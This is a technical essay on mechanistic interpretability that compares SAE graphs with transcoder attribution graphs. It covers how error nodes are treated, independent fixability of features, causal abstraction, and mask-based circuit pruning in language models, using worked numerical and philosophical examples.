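A single contribution can exceed the total because others can be negative. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT-2 Small feature that is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature contributed 314% of the in-bracket feature's activation at the "3". The other contributions must therefore have summed to about −214%, and the main negative one came from a closing-bracket feature.

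A full attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute values of the edges into each node and rescale them to sum to 1. To calculate a node's influence on the output, they multiply the rescaled edges along each path from the node to the output, then add up the products. In the example, p accounts for 6/11 of the influence on t, while q and the error account for 2/11 each, although q lowers t. The default settings keep the most influential nodes, up to 80% of the total influence, which removes about nine nodes in ten. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, this left 55 nodes, while a 95% setting left 236.

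### Errors without causes

The error is a constant recorded from one run of the model, so its node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Ameisen and colleagues say such nodes "pop out of nowhere". In the real network, the error generally changes when the input to the MLP does. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the model's activations predict much of the error in SAEs, and that the outputs of earlier SAEs explain part of it. Some causes of an error may therefore already be in the graph as features.

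This matters when somebody changes a feature. Suppose p and q in the example are in layer 1, and the error comes from the MLP in layer 2. This MLP responds to p by writing (0.5, 1), but the transcoder has no feature for that response. If p is set to zero in the copy, the error stays at (0.5, 1), the input to t falls from 7 to 1, and t stays on. In the real network, the MLP stops writing (0.5, 1), so the input falls to −1 and t switches off. The true effect of p is 8, but the graph shows 6 and assigns the other 2 to an error that seems unrelated to p.

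An SAE graph in the style of Marks and colleagues would have an edge from p to the error, and the route through the error would account for the missing 2. In both kinds of graph, changing a feature by hand leaves the error at that feature's location unchanged, but the two kinds treat errors further downstream differently.

An explanation can also stop at error nodes because they have no incoming edges. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for malware in a prompt with scrambled capitals and partly garbled words, and the model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the garbled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace the features behind the refusal back to anything in the request. Incoming edges would have let them trace past the errors, but they still wouldn't have known what the errors represented.

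The list of active features also comes from the original run, and an intervention can change it. Li (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, using SAEs that keep only the k highest-scoring features. Setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. In one Pythia-70M pair, a prediction that kept the original selection had a median error of 0.739, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. Selecting features again from the predicted scores reduced the error to 0.121. The problem is much smaller for SAEs that keep every positive score, because their features' activations rise from zero and fall back to it gradually instead of jumping. In the pair of this kind that Li tested, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change.

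The better feature predictions led to worse predictions of the model's choice of verb form. Li found that the features entering and leaving the selection add up to a larger change in the activation than actually occurs. Since the activation is the reconstruction plus the error, the error must change to cancel the excess. Updating the features while keeping the old errors can therefore be worse than updating neither.

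### When each kind of error node is defensible

Treating errors as constants is reasonable for explaining why a feature or output had its value on a particular prompt. The contributions add up exactly to that value, and the errors show how much the explanation leaves out. Adding edges into the error nodes would lose this exactness. An error depends on earlier nodes through the MLP's own nonlinearity, which the transcoder was meant to avoid, so these edges would have to be gradient estimates again. There would probably also be a great many of them, since almost anything that enters an MLP layer can affect what the transcoder misses.

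Treating errors as constant is safe for predicting the effects of changing a feature only if the errors hardly respond to that feature or hardly affect the output. Even an error that is small on the original prompt may grow once the feature changes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graph as a source of hypotheses and test them in the original model. They change a feature, hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values over a chosen range of layers, and let the later MLPs run normally, so the parts of their computation that the transcoder misses can respond to the change. The results mostly agreed with the graphs, though the agreement weakened with distance from the change. Because these tests keep the attention patterns fixed, the direct effects of one feature on another are almost guaranteed to match the graph, and only the indirect effects provide a real test.

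Setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the output noticeably, so the researchers had to set them to negative multiples of their original values. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of the mechanisms involved. One would expect this if part of a mechanism is in the error term, since zeroing the features doesn't remove that part.

Errors with causes are better for comparing two inputs, because the error usually differs between them and part of the behavior may depend on that difference. They are also better for estimating the total effect of an early feature, because some of that effect may pass through parts of the network that the dictionary misses. However, the edges into the errors are only estimates.

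### The two procedures compared

| | SAE graph (Marks and colleagues) | Attribution graph (Ameisen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Features and errors of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream | Token embeddings, active transcoder features, MLP errors, likely next tokens |
| Held fixed | Nothing when scoring a node; the nodes in between when scoring an edge | Attention patterns, rescaling divisors, errors |
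| Scope | A dataset, often of paired inputs | One prompt |
| Score of a node | Estimated change in a metric | Share of influence on the output |
| Edge weight | Gradient estimate | Exact within the copy |
| Error node | Depends on earlier nodes and can have incoming edges | A constant with outgoing edges only |

The edges in an attribution graph are exact for the replacement model, but not necessarily for the original model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that most transcoder features, apart from the neuron-like ones, don't match the way the MLP responds to small changes in its input. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information a head moved, but not why it attended where it did.

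Because the two kinds of graph differ in scope, their error nodes mean different things. In an SAE graph, a high average score for an error node indicates that the SAE at that location regularly fails to capture something relevant to the task. In an attribution graph, the error is a single vector from one run, and it may be large just because the prompt is unusual, as with the garbled malware request.

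A graph built from a single prompt also leaves out features whose inactivity affects the output. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", much as the SAE procedure uses paired inputs. They found "can't answer" features in Claude that stay off when the model recognizes a name. Explaining why the model answers requires knowing what suppressed these features, but an attribution graph normally shows only active ones.

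To support claims about a whole task, one can build many attribution graphs and look for what they share. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, did this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the noun that follows is "accountant". They built a graph for each of 458 such examples and several sizes of the open Qwen-3 model. In the graphs, they found features for the coming noun that were active before the model had produced the article. They then picked out such features in every example using a simple rule based on the words each feature promotes and the texts that activate it most.

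Setting these noun features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an" but had almost no effect on the more common "a". The graphs also contained features that promote "a" or "an" directly, apparently as an intermediate step. When Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed, changing the noun features had a much weaker effect, so their influence seems to pass through the intermediate features. This experiment supports that path in the graphs as well as the importance of the noun features.

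### The same choices in other tools

Linear computation graphs, like those of Ge and colleagues, came before attribution graphs. In GPT-2 Small, Ge and colleagues used SAEs for the embeddings and attention outputs and transcoders for the MLP layers. Their error nodes also had no incoming edges, but they deleted all of these nodes before pruning because nobody could interpret them. They also proved that the value of the output node always equals the sum of the contributions from the remaining nodes that have no inputs. This sum shows how much of the output the graph still accounts for, without running the model again. In the small example, deleting the error leaves 5 of the 7. Ge and colleagues went further than Ameisen and colleagues in explaining attention by breaking down each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the token that attends and one at the token it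 attends to.

The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) made attribution graphs widely available. It follows the Anthropic procedure, including error nodes with no incoming edges, and supports both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders in models with up to 14 billion parameters. Given one prompt, it builds a graph that explains either the most likely next tokens or the difference between two tokens' logits, which is similar to the metrics in SAE graphs. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of the influence comes from error nodes. The library doesn't train transcoders, but *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes another open library that trains cross-layer ones.

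Some graphs from 2026 omit the error nodes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies a Gemma 3 model that takes both images and text, lists only embeddings, features and outputs as nodes. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses the same three kinds of node, although its replacement model includes the errors. Without error nodes, the visible edges into a feature may not add up to its input. In the example, they would total 5 when the input is 7, and a reader could not tell that anything was missing.

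Others have extended the replacement model to new parts of networks and new kinds of model. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators, including FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The website Neuronpedia offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that have nodes for attention as well as transcoder features. The attention nodes come from Lorsa, a method introduced in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) that replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads. Each head writes along a single direction, and only a few are active at a time. For each attention node, the site lists the pairs of features that made it attend from one token to another, which the original attribution graphs can't show. But Lorsa only approximates the attention layer, so the attention outputs now have reconstruction errors too.

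## Checking that the nodes can be set independently

An arrow in a causal graph is a claim about what would happen if someone changed one node and left the others alone. The claim makes sense only if such a change is possible, which it isn't for some sets of variables, such as a person's weight in kilograms and their weight in pounds.

The philosopher Woodward turned this point into a condition called independent fixability in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (preprint 2011, published 2015). A set of variables meets the condition if one can set each variable to any value it could take on its own, whatever values separate interventions give the others at the same time. "Can" here means that logic, mathematics, definitions and part-whole relations allow it, whether or not anybody has the equipment to do it.

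Ordinary causal models need the condition because of how they define a cause. *Exclusion Excluded* (Weslake, 2024) gives the standard definition, on which X is a direct cause of Y in a model if some intervention on X would change Y while further interventions hold the model's other variables at some combination of values. The edge weights of an SAE graph come from much the same test. Nobody can run the test if one variable can't change while another is held fixed. Without the condition, the definition would also count some variables as causes when they aren't. In a model whose only variables are weight in kilograms and weight in pounds, changing either one changes the other, so each would count as a cause of the other.

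The condition depends on what a researcher can set, even if those settings never occur normally. Two features that are active on exactly the same texts meet it if a researcher can turn one off and leave the other on. A sum can also meet the condition. The network computes the residual stream, which is a sum, in a separate step, so a researcher can overwrite the result without changing the parts. Total cholesterol can't be set this way because blood doesn't store it separately from the kinds of cholesterol that add up to it.

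### Total cholesterol

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) gives a simplified example in which total cholesterol is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which helps prevent it. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL, 40% have high LDL, and the two are independent.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
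|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

With these numbers, about 48% of the population have heart disease. Suppose a doctor brings a patient's total cholesterol to medium. The patient's risk is 10% if the treatment produces high HDL and low LDL, and 80% if it produces low HDL and high LDL. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous, because the value of the total doesn't determine the values of the underlying causes. A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would give a clear result for whichever drug the doctors used, though a trial of another drug could give the opposite result. Dong adds that the ambiguity would remain even with no confounding and no random error, and concludes that total cholesterol is unsuitable as a cause in such a study.

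Whether a manipulation is ambiguous depends on which effect is measured. Spirtes and Scheines change the table so that both medium rows have a heart disease risk of 0.3. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease, however one does it. But its effect on another disease in the example is still indeterminate, because that disease depends on HDL alone and has a probability of either 0.2 or 0.9. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong (2022) accordingly counts an intervention as well defined only relative to an effect of interest. A node in a mixed graph can therefore be a sound variable for one metric and a poor one for another.

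Error nodes avoid the simplest version of this problem because each is a whole vector. A node for only the length of the error would be as ambiguous as total cholesterol, because many different vectors have the same length.

### Models with constraints

The easy remedy is to keep either the total or its parts out of the model. But doctors need both, because LDL is hard to measure and they estimate it partly from the total and HDL. Standard models would let someone set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, even though LDL and HDL alone would add up to 190. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) therefore extends these models with a set of permissible combinations of values. Not every variable needs an equation, and an intervention has a result only if some permissible combination satisfies all the equations still in force.

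Their first example combines the work of two researchers who study heatstroke, one in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit. The variable U stands for outside conditions:

TC = U

HS = 1 if TC is at least 40, and 0 otherwise

Constraint: TF = 1.8 × TC + 32

Suppose U is 35, so that TC is 35, TF is 95 and HS is 0 (no heatstroke). If we set TC to 40, the constraint moves TF to 104 and HS becomes 1. But if we set TF to 104, the equation for TC still keeps TC at 35, and the constraint rules out 35 °C together with 104 °F. No combination of values then satisfies both the equation and the constraint, so "the patient would get heatstroke" and "the patient would not get heatstroke" are both vacuously true.

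To repair this, Beckers and colleagues introduce the operation disc(TC), which removes the equation for TC and lets the constraint determine its value. If one disconnects TC and sets TF to 104, TC becomes 40 and HS becomes 1.

The same operation makes ambiguous interventions precise. If total cholesterol is raised and only LDL is disconnected, LDL changes by the full amount. Disconnecting all the parts leaves the intervention ambiguous, because any combination of values that adds up to the new total is a solution.

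Beckers and colleagues also describe a point in the plane, located either by its two coordinates or by its distance and angle from the origin. If the point is (3, 4), at distance 5, there are several ways to set its first coordinate to 4. Sliding it sideways gives (4, 4), moving it along the line from the origin gives (4, 5⅓), and rotating it about the origin gives (4, 3). These interventions set the same variable to the same value but differ in which other variables keep their equations.

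### A feature and its error

A feature's strength, its error and the activation they describe are tied together in the same way. In the two-number example, let x_in be the activation that arrives at the SAE's position and x_out the activation that the rest of the network receives. The metric is m = 2x₁ + x₂, computed from x_out, so it is 2 on the clean input (1, 0) and 10 on the patch input (4, 2). In the notation of Beckers and colleagues, the model is

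f = max(0, first number in x_in − 1)

ε = x_in − reconstruction of x_in

x_out = x_in

Constraint: x_out = f · (1, 0) + ε

If we set f to 3 on the clean input, the other equations keep both ε and x_out at (1, 0), but the constraint requires x_out to be (3, 0) + (1, 0) = (4, 0). There is no solution, as with 104 °F. We have to drop one of these conditions, and there are two candidates.

| What to disconnect | Error | Activation passed on | Metric | Effect of the feature |
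|---|---|---|---|---|
| The error (recompute it) | (−2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| The activation (keep the recorded error) | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | 8 | 6 |

Disconnecting both would make the intervention ambiguous, because any activation and error that differ by (3, 0) would do.

Recomputing the error is arithmetically correct, but it keeps the activation the same and changes only its description in terms of the dictionary. The network's output therefore doesn't change, and every feature of every SAE gets a score of zero, which is useless for building a graph. Keeping the recorded error gives the effect of adding (3, 0) to the activation. That effect is a fact about the original network, which would respond to the same addition in the same way if no SAE were involved.

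One can score the error the same way. If the strength stays at 0 and the error is set to its patch value, (1, 2), the activation becomes (1, 2) and the metric becomes 4, so the error's effect is 2. The two effects add up to 8, the total effect of changing the input. This equality depends on the metric being linear.

Once the error's equation no longer includes the manually set strength, f and ε determine x_out, so it doesn't have to be a node. These two variables meet Woodward's condition because any strength combined with any error vector gives an activation that the rest of the network can process. Adding the activation as a third node would bring the contradiction back. A random direction and its leftover vector also meet the condition, so meeting it shows that the variables are coherent but doesn't show whether they are interesting.

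### The gradient that comes out as zero

The choice between the two equations also has a practical side, which Marks and colleagues explain in an appendix. The obvious program computes the reconstruction x̂, computes the error as x − x̂, and passes on x̂ + (x − x̂). When the software works out how the metric changes with a feature's strength, it follows the strength through both copies of x̂, and they cancel:

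∇_f m = ∇_x m · ∇_f (x̂ + x − x̂) = 0

Every feature has a gradient of zero on every input. The program has recomputed the error, as in the first row of the table. In the example, raising the strength by 1 changes the reconstruction by (1, 0) and the error by (−1, 0).

Methods for learning causes from data usually assume that such cancellations don't happen. Spirtes and Scheines call this assumption faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph's structure makes them so. One argument for it is that exact cancellation requires very particular values. But here the definition of the error guarantees cancellation whatever the values are.

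Marks and colleagues fix the problem with a stop-gradient, which treats the error as a constant when calculating gradients. The gradient of m with respect to the strength is then ∇_x m · v, which is (2, 1) · (1, 0) = 2 in the example. Multiplying this by the change in strength, 3, gives the effect of 6 in the table.

The stop-gradient also blocks the gradient that nodes further upstream should receive through the error. On the patch input, the metric should change at a rate of 2 for the first number in the incoming activation and 1 for the second. With the stop-gradient, only the route through the feature is left, so the rates are 2 and 0, because only the error carries the second number. On the clean input, where the feature is off, the stop-gradient leaves both rates at 0. Marks and colleagues therefore add a pass-through gradient, which copies the gradient at x_out back to x_in and restores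 the correct rates of 2 and 1.

Together, the two corrections amount to a single equation for the error:

ε = x_in − reconstruction of x_in

Strength and error both depend on the incoming activation, x_in, and neither causes the other. The error therefore changes when x_in changes, but not when someone sets a strength by hand. In attribution graphs, the errors stay fixed even when something upstream changes.

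Someone who edits features directly, without gradients, faces the same choice. The program has to calculate the error from the unedited strengths. If it edits a strength first and then subtracts the new reconstruction from the activation, the edit will have no effect, and the person could wrongly conclude that the feature doesn't matter.

### Setting a strength is not reading one

Fixing the equation makes the effects well defined, but the strength someone sets can still differ from the strength the encoder would compute from the resulting activation. For example, if someone sets the strength to 0 and the error to (3, 0), the activation is (3, 0). Running the encoder on that activation gives a strength of 3 − 1 = 2 and an error of (1, 0). The later layers receive only the activation, so they behave exactly as they would in an ordinary run where the feature has strength 2, even though the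 experimenter set it to 0.

This pair of values never occurs in an ordinary run, because with this encoder the first number in the error is exactly 1 whenever the feature is on and at most 1 whenever it is off. Nodes are independently fixable only if we can set them to combinations the network would never produce, so cases like this are guaranteed.

They also come up in standard experiments. Setting an error node to zero on the patch input leaves a strength of 3 and an activation of (3, 0), but the encoder would again compute a strength of 2 from that activation. So "feature 0, error (3, 0)" and "feature 3, error (0, 0)" are different node settings that put the network in the same state and therefore have the same downstream effects.

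The metric is still correct in these cases, but the description of the edit can be wrong. For example, a researcher might report that a behavior survives "with the plural feature off" although the encoder would still detect a plural in the edited activation. Researchers can check for this with little compute by running the encoder on the edited activation and reporting any large difference from the intended feature strengths. The same check will show whether the edit has turned on other features.

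### Can a feature cause anything?

Philosophers of mind have long argued about a problem of the same form, called the exclusion problem, whose best-known advocate is Jaegwon Kim. Suppose a decision supervenes on a brain state (its base), meaning that the decision can't differ unless the brain state does. If the brain state is enough to cause a movement, there seems to be nothing left for the decision to cause. Likewise, a feature's strength can't differ unless the activation does, and the activation is enough to cause everything downstream.

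Baumgartner (2013), in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, restates an argument that derives the problem from Woodward's (2003) theory of causation. Testing whether the decision causes the movement requires an intervention on the decision that is independent of every cause of the movement whose route doesn't pass through the decision. But changing the decision always changes the brain state, which has such a route. No intervention qualifies, so the decision doesn't cause the movement. Leaving the brain state out of the graph doesn't help, because the definition of an intervention covers causes of the movement whether or not they are in the graph. If it covered only those in the graph, a mere correlate could pass as a cause whenever the common cause was left out.

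*Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (Woodward, 2022) argues that such arguments hold the wrong things fixed. On this view, an intervention on a higher-level variable simultaneously changes its lower-level base to fit the new value, so the base is not a confounder and should not be controlled for. The analogies are persuasive, since nobody would test the effect of total cholesterol by changing it while holding LDL and HDL fixed, or test a medicine while holding its chemical composition fixed. Woodward therefore revised the definitions to exempt variables related by definition or supervenience.

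One of Baumgartner's two main objections is that the analogies concern things that reduce to their parts. Total cholesterol is just LDL and HDL together, so they can't confound a test of it. But the philosophers who want to use Woodward's theory to defend mental causation believe that mental properties don't reduce to physical ones. If they are right, it is far from clear that the physical base can't confound the test.

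The other objection is that no experiment can distinguish a graph in which both the decision and the brain state have arrows to the next physical event from one in which only the brain state does. The graphs make different predictions only about what would happen if someone changed the decision while holding the brain state fixed, which is impossible. Yet Woodward's revised definitions always favor the graph with the extra arrow. Baumgartner concludes that the arrow reflects either an unsupported metaphysical assumption or a convention about how to draw graphs. Woodward would accept something close to the second reading, since on an interventionist view two graphs that make the same predictions about every possible intervention represent the same causal structure.

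Weslake argues that the best version of the interventionist theory makes the exclusion principle false, but that this exposes a weakness in the theory. Stern and Eva (2020), in *Antireductionist Interventionism*, address a later challenge by Alexander Gebharter, who argues that the exclusion argument succeeds after all. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, develop what they consider the strongest interventionist version of the argument and propose a new way to avoid its conclusion.

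For features, holding the base fixed gives the first row of the earlier table, where the activation stays at (1, 0) and no feature has any effect. Anyone who publishes a graph with feature nodes has already accepted Woodward's position, at least in practice.

Accepting Woodward's position still leaves open which intervention to make. The feature has strength 3 at (4, 0), (4, 2) and (4, −5), where the metric is 8, 10 and 3 respectively. Holding the error at its recorded value selects (4, 0), but this is an additional decision, and it can conflict with Woodward's requirement that the base fit the higher-level value. For example, if the clean activation were (0.5, 0), setting the strength to 3 and keeping the error would give (3.5, 0), from which the encoder would compute a strength of 2.5. Making the encoder compute 3 would require changing the error.

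Baumgartner's point about reduction matters little here, because a feature's strength is by construction a function of the activation. Features are therefore more like total cholesterol than like decisions as non-reductive philosophers think of them. The point about evidence still applies. No experiment on the network would distinguish a graph in which a plural feature drives the verb from one in which the activation drives the verb and the feature is only a readout.

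This limits what "the feature causes the plural verb" can mean. An experiment can show that moving the activation a certain distance in a certain direction changes the verb, and that it does so reliably across sentences and values of the error. A learned feature's direction can be more or less reliable in this way than a random one. But an experiment can't show that the feature has an influence beyond that of the activation.

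### Changing one feature among many

The example has only one feature, but real dictionaries have thousands, many at less than a right angle to one another. Suppose a second feature points along (0.6, 0.8). We can raise the first feature's strength by 3 without changing the second's, so independent fixability holds. But this moves the activation by (3, 0), so any later part of the network that reads along (0.6, 0.8) receives 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 more than before. The network may therefore respond as if both features had changed, even though the graph shows a change only in the first.

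Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, study how far one can avoid this. In their theoretical model, each concept has a strength and a unit direction, the activation is the sum of the directions weighted by strength, and the network reads each concept back by taking a dot product with its direction. If someone raises concept j by δ, the reading of each other concept k changes by δ (v_k · v_j). Miller and colleagues put an upper limit on how far this can push the output probabilities from what a perfectly isolated change would produce. One part of the limit is there before anyone intervenes. The part due to the intervention is proportional to

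δ² · Σ_{k≠j} (v_k · v_j)²

With more features than dimensions, the sum of a feature's squared overlaps with the others can't be zero for every feature, and the Welch bound gives a lower bound on its average. For 65,536 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, the average must be at least 27. If the overlap is spread evenly, each feature overlaps every other by about 0.02. Overlaps that small could be harmless if the later layers filter out weak signals, which the dot products in the theoretical model can't do.

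Miller and colleagues took an SAE of this size and trained it further with a penalty on overlaps between features. They inserted it halfway through Gemma-2-2B, froze the feature directions, and fine-tuned the language model around it on mathematics questions. Everything in this model has to pass through the SAE, so there is no error term and no need to choose an equation for one. However, the results describe a network adapted to its dictionary and may not hold for the original model.

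Miller and colleagues then identified 12 features for male first names and chose 30 word problems about men. Whenever the feature for the name in the problem became active, they turned it off and inserted the feature for another name. The combinations gave 3,960 cases. With the strongest penalty, the model used the inserted name 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Its accuracy on the problems was about the same. They also ran the experiments on Llama 3.2 1B and on features for places and animals.

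The increase from 62.2% to 74.9% shows that the insertion works more often, but not that it leaves everything else unchanged. Two other measures come closer to capturing that, and they improved much less. The share of the original answer's tokens that reappeared in the same order rose from 76.3% to 77.3%, and a measure of how much the pattern of active features changed fell from 0.222 to 0.214. Both differences are statistically significant, but the two milder penalties gave worse results than no penalty on both measures. The evidence that less overlap makes interventions more isolated is therefore suggestive at best.

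Even a clean swap can have an effect that depends on context. In one example, Miller and colleagues replaced the feature for "Mike" with one that is active on text about aquariums. The problem was about someone who writes letters to friends, and the model called the writer "Aquaman" and still reached the correct answer of 624 pages. The inserted feature supplied "aqua", and the rest of the sentence evidently required a person. This is compatible with independent fixability, which concerns whether variables can be set independently and allows the effect of one to depend on the others. But a feature's label, taken from the texts that activate it, may be a poor guide to what the feature will do in a different sentence.

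The stable accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks. Miller and colleagues point out that the person's name has no influence on the answer to the problem, so changing it should not affect the arithmetic. A harder test would be to swap a feature that represents one of the quantities, since an isolated intervention there should change the answer by the right amount.

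## Placing whole components beside features

A feature and its error can share a graph because one can set each of them to any value, whatever the value of the other (independent fixability). Larger nodes raise the same question of whether one can set them independently. A researcher who wants to study one MLP layer closely and keep the rest of the graph simple might use features and an error node for that layer, and a single node for each attention head elsewhere. These nodes differ in size but are not nested. Another researcher might start from a graph with the features of an attention layer and add a node for the whole layer. The features are then nested inside the new node, because the layer's output and its features are two descriptions of the same vector.

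### Which variables one can group

Causal abstraction is the theory of when a coarse causal model correctly summarizes a finer one. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate it with an election. There are 99 voters, and a campaign can air one, both or neither of two advertisements. The detailed model has one variable per vote, while the coarse model has only the winner and the vote totals for three groups of 33 voters.

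The definition that they expect to be most useful in practice is constructive abstraction. It sorts the low-level variables into groups Z₁, …, Zₙ, with one more group for anything the coarse model ignores. Each high-level variable is a function of its own group:

Yᵢ = τᵢ(Zᵢ)

Every low-level variable belongs to exactly one group, so it contributes to at most one high-level variable. Interventions must also have matching effects in the two models. Changing some votes and then adding up the totals must give the same result as setting those totals in the coarse model. Every setting of the high-level variables must also be achievable through some low-level change.

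The groups can be any size. We could replace the first 33 voters with their total and keep the other 66 as individual variables. Likewise, a graph can have one node for everything a head writes and thousands of nodes for the MLP layer after it.

The encoder computes each feature's strength from all the coordinates of an activation, so grouping neurons cannot separate two features that depend on the same neurons. The low-level model therefore has to be the rewritten network of an SAE graph, in which the feature strengths and the error are separate variables that can be grouped.

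Nested nodes break the rule about groups. Suppose the election model contains both the total for the first group and the vote of voter 3, who belongs to it. Voter 3 then contributes to two high-level variables, and nobody can set the total to 0 and voter 3's vote to "yes" at the same time. The same problem arises with a layer's output, which is the sum of its features' contributions, a bias and the error. If the layer, all its features and the error are nodes, setting the layer's output to a new value contradicts the values of the others. A model with constraints can include them all, but only if somebody specifies which equations an intervention overrides.

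If the graph contains only one feature beside its layer, there is no contradiction, but the result is just as unhelpful. If we hold the layer's output fixed and change the feature's strength, the error, which isn't in the graph, changes to offset the difference, just as it does when a program recomputes it. The graph will show no direct effect from the feature, but only because the layer's node already includes it.

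Nodes can also overlap without one containing the other. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 pixels and two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half must be too, so one cannot set the two counts independently. A single count for the union of the two halves avoids this problem.

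An SAE trained on an attention layer's whole output can have features that draw on several heads. If it does, a graph can't split head 10.2 into these features and keep the layer's other eleven heads as nodes, because the features also describe what those heads write. The options are to split the whole layer into features, keep all twelve heads as nodes, or train an SAE on head 10.2's output alone.

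### One setting, several realizations

Variables can be merged into one large node only if every way of realizing a setting of that node has the same effects on the other nodes. Sorting the variables into separate groups doesn't guarantee this. Beckers and Halpern point out that one shouldn't merge X, Y and Z into X + Y + Z if different values with the same sum lead to different outcomes. Total cholesterol has this problem. The election model meets the condition because the winner depends only on the totals, not on which 20 members of a group voted "yes".

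An attention head also meets this condition if its node's value is everything the head writes, at every token. Later layers receive nothing else from the head, so what happens inside it can affect them only through that output. The condition fails when the node has a simpler value, such as a single number for how strongly the head is writing.

Head 10.2 of GPT-2 Small copies digits and also completes web addresses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it writes (4, 0) when it copies a digit and (0, 4) when it continues an address. Both vectors have length 4, so the head's strength is 4 in both cases. A later feature for digits reads along (1, 0). Setting the head's strength to 4 raises this feature's input by 4 or leaves it unchanged, depending on which vector the head writes. The arrow from the head to the digit feature therefore has no definite meaning. Using the whole vector as the node's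 value, or giving the two functions separate nodes, could repair the graph.

In many graphs, an attention head is either on or off. This is harmless for a single prompt, because "on" refers to one recorded vector. Over a dataset, "on" covers many vectors with different effects, and an arrow can at best represent the average effect. "Off" also needs a definition, because it can mean replacing the head's output with zero, an average, or the value from another input.

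Real networks will rarely satisfy these conditions exactly once a node's value is simpler than the full vector. Beckers and Halpern left approximate abstraction to later work. *Efficient Discovery of Approximate Causal Abstractions via Neural Mechanism Sparsification* (Asiaee, 2026) treats pruning as a search for such approximations. The method estimates how much replacing a unit with a constant would change the network's behavior under interventions, which avoids testing every candidate by brute force.

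### The residual stream as an effect

The residual stream is the sum of what earlier layers wrote to it, so a graph with nodes for both the stream and those layers seems to be a clear case of nesting, with a whole beside its parts.

The reply is that the network computes the sum in a separate step, after the layers have written their outputs. Consider a model with one block, two heads and an MLP layer, and treat every vector as a single number:

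x_mid = x₀ + h₁ + h₂

x_out = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

If the embedding x₀ is 1 and the heads write 2 and 3, the stream x_mid is their sum, 6. A researcher can overwrite x_mid with 10 without changing what the heads wrote. The stream is an ordinary effect of the heads, and one causal model can include all these variables. A layer's output and its features are related differently, because the features describe the output and no later step in the original network produces one from the other.

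This reply works only if everything downstream reads the same x_mid. Many circuits don't meet that requirement, because their authors cut individual edges. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, show how this works by writing the stream out in full:

x_out = x₀ + h₁ + h₂ + MLP(x₀ + h₁ + h₂)

Each term now has its own edge to each place where it is used. If a researcher cuts the edge from the first head to the MLP layer, the layer receives 1 + 3 = 4. The output still includes the head's contribution directly, so it is 6 + MLP(4). x_mid no longer has a single value, since it is 4 in the MLP layer's input and 6 in the output's sum. A graph whose edges can be cut separately should therefore have heads and MLP layers as nodes and leave out the stream.

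A similar problem arises if a graph has a stream node and also an edge that bypasses it, from an early head straight to a later MLP layer. When someone sets the stream to a new value, it's unclear whether that value already includes the head's contribution or whether they should add it. The SAE graphs of Marks and colleagues avoid this because holding the stream's features and error constant blocks every edge that would skip a layer. The stream has to be held constant at all tokens, because later attention layers could otherwise get the same information from another token.

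Even where the residual stream is a proper effect of an early head, the stream's score will count the head's influence a second time. This affects how to divide credit between them, but it doesn't make the causal model incoherent.

### Masks on blocks, heads and neurons

In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) search for a circuit at several levels of detail at once. They put masks, or adjustable switches, on whole attention and MLP layers (which they call blocks), on heads, and on neurons in both kinds of layer. They use 55,465 masks for GPT-2 Small.

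The method runs the model on a clean input and on a corrupted one that calls for a different answer. Each node then passes on a mixture of its two values:

h = m · h_clean + (1 − m) · h_corrupted

The mask m lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all the masks together to minimize

(1 − λ)(L_faith + L_task) + λ Σᵢ P(mᵢ > 0)

L_faith is the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the full model's. L_task is zero if the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's by a chosen margin, and otherwise equals the shortfall. The last term penalizes the probability that a mask is on. Haider and colleagues rescale this penalty within each grain so that tens of thousands of neuron masks don't outweigh 24 block masks. The constant λ sets the balance, and they used values from 0.7 to 0.95.

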